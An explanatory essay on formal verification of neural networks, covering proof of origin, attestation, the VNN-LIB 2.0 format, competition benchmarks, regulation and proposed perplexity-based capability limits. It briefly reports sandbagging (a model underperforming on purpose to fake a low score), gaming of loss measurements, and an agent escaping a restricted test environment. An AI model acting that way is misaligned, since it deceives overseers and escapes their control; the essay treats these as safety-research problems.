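A proven low score doesn't put an upper bound on a capability. A developer that wants its model to look harmless can use poor prompts, or a model that underperforms on purpose, and still produce a valid proof of the low score.

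### Secure hardware

Some chips can produce signed evidence of which software they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. The signature also covers a fresh number from the user, so that nobody can reuse an old signature. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the published one. If the program also fingerprints the weights it loads, the user learns which model is running. Google's Private AI Compute uses this kind of hardware.

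Attestation needs much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the model runs almost as usual, and it doesn't limit the length of the text. But the user has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of the keys and the attested program. The provider usually has the chips in its own building, where it can tamper with them. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract such keys from fully updated servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with a stolen key can sign any fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof has no such key to steal, and the user doesn't have to trust the provider's machines.

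Other cryptographic methods need less computation. In one, the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only a few entries, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds where a full proof takes minutes, but a single check may miss a small change. For everyday use, attestation or random checks seem good enough to deter a provider from quietly substituting a cheaper model. If the provider has a lot to gain from cheating, the full proof is worth the extra computation.

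### Joining the two kinds of proof

Suppose a verifier has proved a property ψ of the weights w, and the provider has committed to w with the fingerprint c. The two results are

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds, where f has the weights behind c,

y = f(x), where f has the weights behind c.

Together they imply that any reply y to a prompt x in X has the property ψ.

If a user can check ψ by reading a single reply, the first proof adds little. Combining the proofs is more useful for properties that no single output reveals. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a secret network, and a verifier has proved that a higher income never lowers the score. An applicant who receives a score with a proof that the network produced it then knows that a lower income could not have raised it. She couldn't learn this from her score alone, and the lender never has to publish the network.

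Someone still has to check the first proof, and the certificate can't be checked without the weights. An inspector whom both sides trust could confirm that the weights match c and run the checker on them. Alternatively, the lender could give a zero-knowledge proof that the checker accepted the certificate when run on the weights that match c. This is possible in principle because checking a certificate is an ordinary computation, but the proof would take a lot of computation for a large certificate.

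Both proofs must also describe the same arithmetic. Cryptographic proofs usually work with integers, so systems such as Attestable's convert the model's multiplications to integers. A verifier's result about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the converted one. Verifying the converted network instead, including its rounding steps, also removes the mismatch between real-number arithmetic and what the program computes, because integer arithmetic gives the same result on every chip.

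For now, the two techniques work at very different scales. FlashProve handles a model about 235,000 times as large as the largest network Duong and colleagues tested. A user of a large language model could therefore learn exactly which weights produced a reply, but hardly anything would have been proved about those weights.

A proof that the committed weights lack some dangerous ability would not show that the company has no model with that ability. A proof of origin covers only the reply it comes with, so the company could run a second model and send its output to people who don't ask for proof.

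## Why would many developers and deployers use the same tools?

An aircraft supplier, a power company and an AI laboratory make very different products, but each may have to prove something about a neural network to outsiders who don't simply trust the developer. The argument for treating verification as a shared research problem rests on three claims. Building a good verifier is expensive, but anyone can use it afterwards. A proof convinces outsiders only if they accept the program that checks it. Much of the benefit of better tools goes to people other than the developer who pays for them, so developers working alone will spend too little on them.

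### Does the argument hold?

The proportion of cost saved by sharing a verifier depends on how much work remains for each user. Suppose building a verifier costs F and applying it to one product costs c, mostly for preparing the network and writing the specification. Then n developers pay a total of n(F + c) if each builds its own verifier, and F + nc if they share one. With F = 100, c = 10 and n = 20, sharing cuts the total from 2,200 to 300, or by 86%. If c is 200, sharing cuts it from 6,000 to 4,100, or by 32%.

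Existing verifiers are general enough to share. α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark in the 2026 competition, from collision avoidance to power grids. Marabou grew out of a program for checking neural networks used in aircraft, and Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, recommend it to safety engineers in any industry. In one of their examples, a network classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, and the verifier would show that no small change in the input makes the network confuse slow with fast.

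AI is making verifiers easier to build, which weakens the first claim. Vibecheck, the AI-written runner-up in the 2026 competition, took only two months to build. If any company can do the same, sharing the program itself saves less. However, Vibecheck relied heavily on methods that other groups had published, so it could be built quickly partly because of earlier sharing.

If verifiers are cheap to develop, the second claim becomes more important, because outsiders will face many unfamiliar programs. If 20 developers each bring their own verifier to five regulators, the regulators must do 100 reviews of large programs. If all the verifiers produce certificates in one format, each regulator can review one small checker instead, for a total of five reviews. This seems the best reason to share tools, though it applies more to the format and checker than to the verifier. However, a bug in a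 shared checker could affect everyone's proofs. Several independent checkers for the same format would reduce that risk, but so far most verifiers that produce certificates use their own formats.

The third claim is true of only some costs. In 1994, a division error in Intel's Pentium processor led the company to take a $475 million charge, and chip makers have since had an obvious reason to pay for formal verification themselves. A developer of a general-purpose model, however, may bear only a small part of the harm the model does, and its rivals can use any technique it publishes. Developers are therefore likely to spend too little on theory, formats and benchmarks, while a company that needs approval for one product may be willing to pay for proofs about that product.

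### A common language for networks and properties

Most verifiers already accept the same file formats. They read networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which describes the layers and weights, and they read the properties to be checked in VNN-LIB. A developer can therefore train a network with one company's software and give the same two files to a dozen verifiers.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. To prove that an output y stays between 0 and 1, the developer writes the condition

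y < 0 or y > 1,

and the property holds if the verifier shows that no allowed input meets it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the author of a specification has to do this negation by hand. A small slip can be serious. If the developer writes "and" instead of "or", no number meets the condition, so every sound verifier will report a proof whatever the network does.

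*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out to repair deeper faults in the first version of the language. That version had no precise grammar, so the developers of different verifiers accepted slightly different files. A file could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people merged them into one, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. The first version also did not specify whether numbers were real or rounded, or define exactly which mathematical question a file represented. Without such a definition, nobody could prove that a verifier answers the question correctly.

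Version 2.0 can express many more of the properties that developers care about. A lender that wants to show that a higher income never lowers a score can declare a network f and a second copy marked as equal to it. If x₁ is income, and x and x′ are two applicants, the file asks for

x₁ ≤ x₁′, xᵢ = xᵢ′ for every other i, and f(x) > f(x′).

If no pair of applicants meets these conditions, the property holds. Marking the copy as equal lets the verifier apply limits it has computed for one network to the other. A file can also describe a network that takes a photograph and other data as input, or put conditions on values inside a network, such as those in an attention layer.

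The new version requires the author to state which kind of number the network uses. Since most verifiers ignore rounding, Roy and colleagues added a type called "real", which explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network's arithmetic as exact. The result may still fail on a real computer, but anyone who reads the file can see that its author accepted this risk.

VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot express statements that alternate "for every" with "there is", because every file is a query about whether inputs exist that meet some conditions. A developer could still look for a hidden trigger that works on ten particular images by declaring ten copies of the network and searching for one pattern that fools all of them. But the language cannot express a search for one pattern that works on every image of a cat, and it cannot express a success rate.

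ONNX lacks a formal definition of what each network file computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but by 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues worked around this by listing the few things that VNN-LIB needs from any network format and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They then wrote out the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. Any proof about an ONNX file still depends on an informal description of what the file computes.

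Researchers have adopted the new version quickly. Its developers asked for comments on a draft in July 2025 and announced the release that December on vnn-list, the field's mailing list. Ladner and colleagues report that seven months later, every benchmark in the competition's main track came in both the old and new formats. Four of the six benchmarks in its second track existed only in the new format, including one on monotonicity and one that compares versions of the collision-avoidance networks. Most tools could read most of the files. The organisers want to drop the old version next year.

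The organisers of the competition, VNN-COMP, count more than 50 participants and 100 benchmarks since the first workshop in 2019. They have also published the platform that runs the tests, so anyone with a suitable server can repeat them. Commercial licences still make this harder. Four of the 13 tools in 2026 needed the solver Gurobi for at least some questions, and two needed MATLAB. PyRAT, which came third, is closed-source, with a free licence for academic research. To repeat a result, an outsider may therefore have to buy software whose code only the vendor can inspect. NNV's developers have rewritten it in Python, without the need for MATLAB, to make it easier to adopt.

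### From aircraft parts to chatbots

The competition's benchmarks and a few industrial projects show what different users would want to prove.

| Use | What the network does | What its users want to prove | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maintenance | Estimates the remaining life of a component | Sensor errors change the estimate little, and more wear never raises it | Public benchmark and a study with the regulator |
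| Power grids | Predicts good settings for generators | The settings nearly satisfy the grid's physical limits | Public benchmark |
| CERN cooling tower | Imitates a slower controller | The network can use a given range of fan speeds | Researchers have checked selected properties |
| Databases | Predicts where a record is, or how many records match a query | The error stays within a limit | Public benchmark with adapted networks |
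| Video streaming | Chooses the video quality | The output stays near its expected value and moves in the right direction | Public benchmark with adapted networks |
| Medical chatbots | Classifies sentences before a larger model sees them | Every point in a region gets the right label | Public benchmark for the filter, not the chatbot |
| Frontier language models | Performs almost any task with text | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests only, since nobody has a formula |

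Aviation has gone furthest in connecting proofs with approval. Collins Aerospace, a large supplier of aircraft systems, contributed three networks that estimate how long parts such as bearings or pumps will last. Airlines could use the estimates to replace parts as they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule, and pilots could see them in flight. The networks take 400 to 800 sensor values as input. In the robustness questions, between two and 16 of these values can change by 5% to 40%. In other questions, the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

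Collins offered the benchmark because certification authorities will want evidence that a network has no unintended functions. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a 2023 joint study by Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), uses a remaining-life estimator to show how formal proofs could supply such evidence. Collins has a private reason to pay for proofs but still gains from sharing, since the regulator has to understand and accept the method. But most of the robustness and monotonicity questions cover small regions around recorded sensor readings, so answering all of them would leave most possible readings unexamined.

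For power grids, researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory supplied neural networks that predict how to run generators at low cost. The verifier has to show that, for any electricity demand near a known case, the power flowing into each point of the grid nearly equals the power flowing out, and that lines, generators and voltages stay within or close to their limits. The researchers note that the changes in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws. A proof would therefore be useful evidence about the network, but a grid operator would still have to decide whether it covers the demands that actually occur.

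CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is exploring neural networks for its accelerators and industrial plant. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports first steps towards verifying a network for radiation monitors and an ongoing study of the robustness of one that aligns crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. It also describes an unusual kind of proof, which shows that a network *can* do something. To show that a cooling tower's network can choose a fan speed in a certain range, the researchers ask the verifier to prove that it never does. A counterexample is an input for which the network chooses such a speed, so finding one proves that it can.

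In databases, a network can replace the index by predicting where the program should look for a record. If a verifier proves that the prediction is never wrong by more than 100 positions, the program can search the 201 positions centered on it and be sure of finding any record that exists. Without a proof, it would need a slower search to fall back on. Another network estimates how many records match a query, and widening the query should never lower the estimate.

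These uses also show how much preparation a shared tool can require. The original database index was a tree of small networks, in which the first network chose which one to run next. Verifiers handle such switches badly, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree. The power-grid researchers put sines and cosines inside their network because VNN-LIB could not express them. Adding such calculations does not change a network's predictions, but retraining produces a different network, and a proof about it does not apply to the tree that a database might actually use.

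Current tools are least useful to frontier developers, who have the most to gain from a proof that a model stays below a capability threshold. These developers could formally verify small filters and the software around a model today, or use a system such as FlashProve to show which model produced an answer, but none of this proves any limit on what the model itself can do.

### What public rules ask for

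The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, make the system as resilient as possible to errors, and take suitable measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

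The Act doesn't require a proof, and it sets no ε within which a classifier's answer must stay the same, so a provider can try to comply through testing alone. How much demand for verification the Act creates will depend largely on technical standards. Fink and colleagues list three that recommend formal methods for high-risk uses: ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, and ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469 for AI more generally. But IEC 61511, the main safety standard for process industries such as chemicals, doesn't yet cover neural networks. If a standard accepted certificates in a common format, many companies would have a reason to produce them, and the delay gives standards bodies time to write such a standard.

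### Cooperation between rivals

Governments that distrust each other may find verification research easier to share than most other research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, and concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose contributors include researchers from the United States and China, argues that competitors have a common interest in some safety research, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

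Bucknall and colleagues also discuss checks on agreements between states, but their reasoning fits proof checkers well. Each side can read a checker's code, compile it and run it on its own computers without showing the other its weights. One risk is that a verifier also searches for counterexamples, and a counterexample to a robustness property is an attack. This risk is currently small for large language models, because ordinary attacks work far better on them than verifiers do.

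An agreement between rivals also needs something to measure. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that AI companies could share. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

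and its perplexity is exp(L). A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Developers would also agree on ways to test models and to check each other's safety claims. OpenAI published its own scores. GPT-3.5 stands at roughly 0.99, and the company's latest models are below 0.8. (Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these figures must be losses or use some other scale.)

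OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did give a reason for sharing that matches the third claim above. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and its leaders said the pause had hurt the company competitively. A company that takes such precautions alone is at a disadvantage, even though everyone benefits from them.

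Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, gives the details.

The first drawback is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

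Kaplan also argues that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no effort, without making the model weaker. For example, suppose a model gives the right token a score of ln 9 and the only other token a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the developer halves every score, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the loss on this token rises from 0.105 to 0.288. Anyone who runs the model can restore its exact original behaviour by doubling the scores. An inspector could catch this trick by trying several scales, but a developer has many other ways to change how it trains or what it reports.

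Cryptography wouldn't solve this problem. A developer could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof that its secret weights have a certain loss on an agreed text. Such a proof would also be valid for the model with halved scores, but the limit would still have failed because that model, like the network with one weight set to 0, is one small change away from an ability that the measurement misses.

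Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

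Ivanov quantified the first drawback in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He estimated that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rises 52% as fast as it does at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate would hold for those companies, particularly if a limit left them with no other way to improve their models.

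The exchange is stronger evidence for shared research than for perplexity as a measure of capability. Two of the leading competitors want common measurements and have published sensitive data to start developing them. But they want an upper bound on capability, and neither perplexity nor Kaplan's additional measures can guarantee one.

### Do specifications and proofs carry over?

Sceptics can point out that users often can't share the part of verification that takes the most work. A lender, for example, has no use for a specification that limits fan speed. Fink and colleagues describe how three people produce a specification for one controller. A safety engineer states the risk, a control engineer turns it into a requirement such as a temperature range, and an expert in formal methods writes it in logic. The three use different terms and often misunderstand each other, so they may have to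 repeat the process several times. This work makes c large in the calculation above.

Some of this work carries over, because the form of a property can stay the same when the numbers change. Aircraft parts, video streaming and bank loans all use monotonicity, for example. Software can also help engineers write logic without an expert. Fink and colleagues hope to build tools like FRET, which NASA's Ames Research Center uses for this purpose. VNN-LIB 2.0 helps in a smaller way, because a file describes only a network's inputs and outputs and usually stays valid after a developer rebuilds the network. The objection still seems mostly right, since sharing reduces the work of proving a property but leaves each user to decide what to prove.

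Retraining raises a similar difficulty, because a proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to the next. Here researchers have made more progress. Take the small network from earlier sections, with inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose that retraining changes one weight from 1 to 1.1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.1·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The old proof of y ≥ −0.25 split the inputs by the sign of x₁ − x₂, and the same split still works. Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the output is 2.1x₂ − 0.1x₁, which is at least −0.1. Where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, it is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0. The verifier has to recalculate these two lower bounds, but it doesn't have to search for the split again. If the weight had become 1.3, the output at (1, 0) would be −0.3 and the property would be false, so a verifier has to check the old proof against the new weights every time.

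*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses splits in this way when a developer makes small changes to a network. On average, this was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the collision-avoidance networks. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) records regions of values inside the original network that guarantee the property holds. If the values in a compressed copy also stay inside one of these regions, and the later layers still map that region to acceptable outputs, the verifier can stop early. This made verification up to 4.1 times as fast.

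VNN-LIB 2.0 supports such comparisons directly. A file can mark two networks as having the same structure but different weights, so the verifier can try using limits found for one to help verify the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically. All these methods require the old and new networks to match closely, though. They help a company that compresses a controller or retrains it on a month of new data, but they offer much less to a frontier developer whose next model has a different structure. Even a fourfold speedup would not make a proof about a large language model feasible.

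### False assurance and faster deployment

A certificate can also mislead people who don't read what it proves. A buyer who hears that a medical chatbot has a "formally verified" filter may assume that its advice is safe, although the proof covers only regions of numbers that represent certain sentences. Confusing "and" with "or" in the specification is worse, because the certificate would be valid but guarantee nothing. A common language makes such errors easier to find, since anyone can read the file and test it on a network that should fail. Developers would need to publish the specification with every certificate, and buyers or regulators would need someone who can understand it.

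If a safety team can pay one more salary for work on a frontier model this year, testing or monitoring is probably a better use of the money than verification. Testing can find dangerous abilities now, and monitoring can catch some misuse as it happens, while no verifier can yet prove a meaningful upper bound on the model's abilities. The case for verification is stronger for a small controller with five inputs, where a verifier can settle in seconds what no number of tests could. It is also stronger for long-term research, because more testing will not by itself produce a method that covers every prompt.

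Cheaper assurance might increase total harm by making deployment easier. If verification halves the rate of failures but leads companies to deploy three times as many systems, the number of failures rises by half. This could happen without carelessness, as the case of CERN's controllers illustrates. Fink and colleagues note that conventional controllers based on a physical model satisfy their safety limits by construction, whereas networks can behave unpredictably. Given a better verifier, an engineer might replace a controller that came with a guarantee with a network whose guarantee is narrower.

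Whether this is a reason to hold back depends on what companies would do otherwise. An aviation regulator can refuse approval until it has enough evidence, so better verification leads to more networks in aircraft, but also to safer ones. Chatbot companies have deployed their products to hundreds of millions of people without any proof, so the lack of one probably isn't holding them back. The worry is most serious for limits like those OpenAI's leaders propose, which would let a company build a more capable model once it showed enough safeguards. Accepting a weak certificate as one of those safeguards would do direct harm.

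### Who pays for the research

Universities and public bodies have done most of the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration and Intel supported the first proofs about the collision-avoidance networks, by Katz and colleagues. The European Research Council funded a project at Oxford that advertised for researchers on vnn-list in 2019. The British agency ARIA funds the Safeguarded AI programme, and the nonprofit Alignment Research Center funded the compact proofs about small transformers.

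The competition runs on little money. Its organisers, mostly academics, look for sponsors to pay for cash prizes. Ladner and colleagues say that renting computers for all the tools and benchmarks has become expensive, which is one reason they published their testing platform. University groups and a French public research institute entered 12 of the 13 tools in 2026, and an unaffiliated developer entered the other. None came from a company that builds frontier language models. Anthropic has paid for proofs about ordinary software and for FlashProve, but neither project addresses what a model can do.
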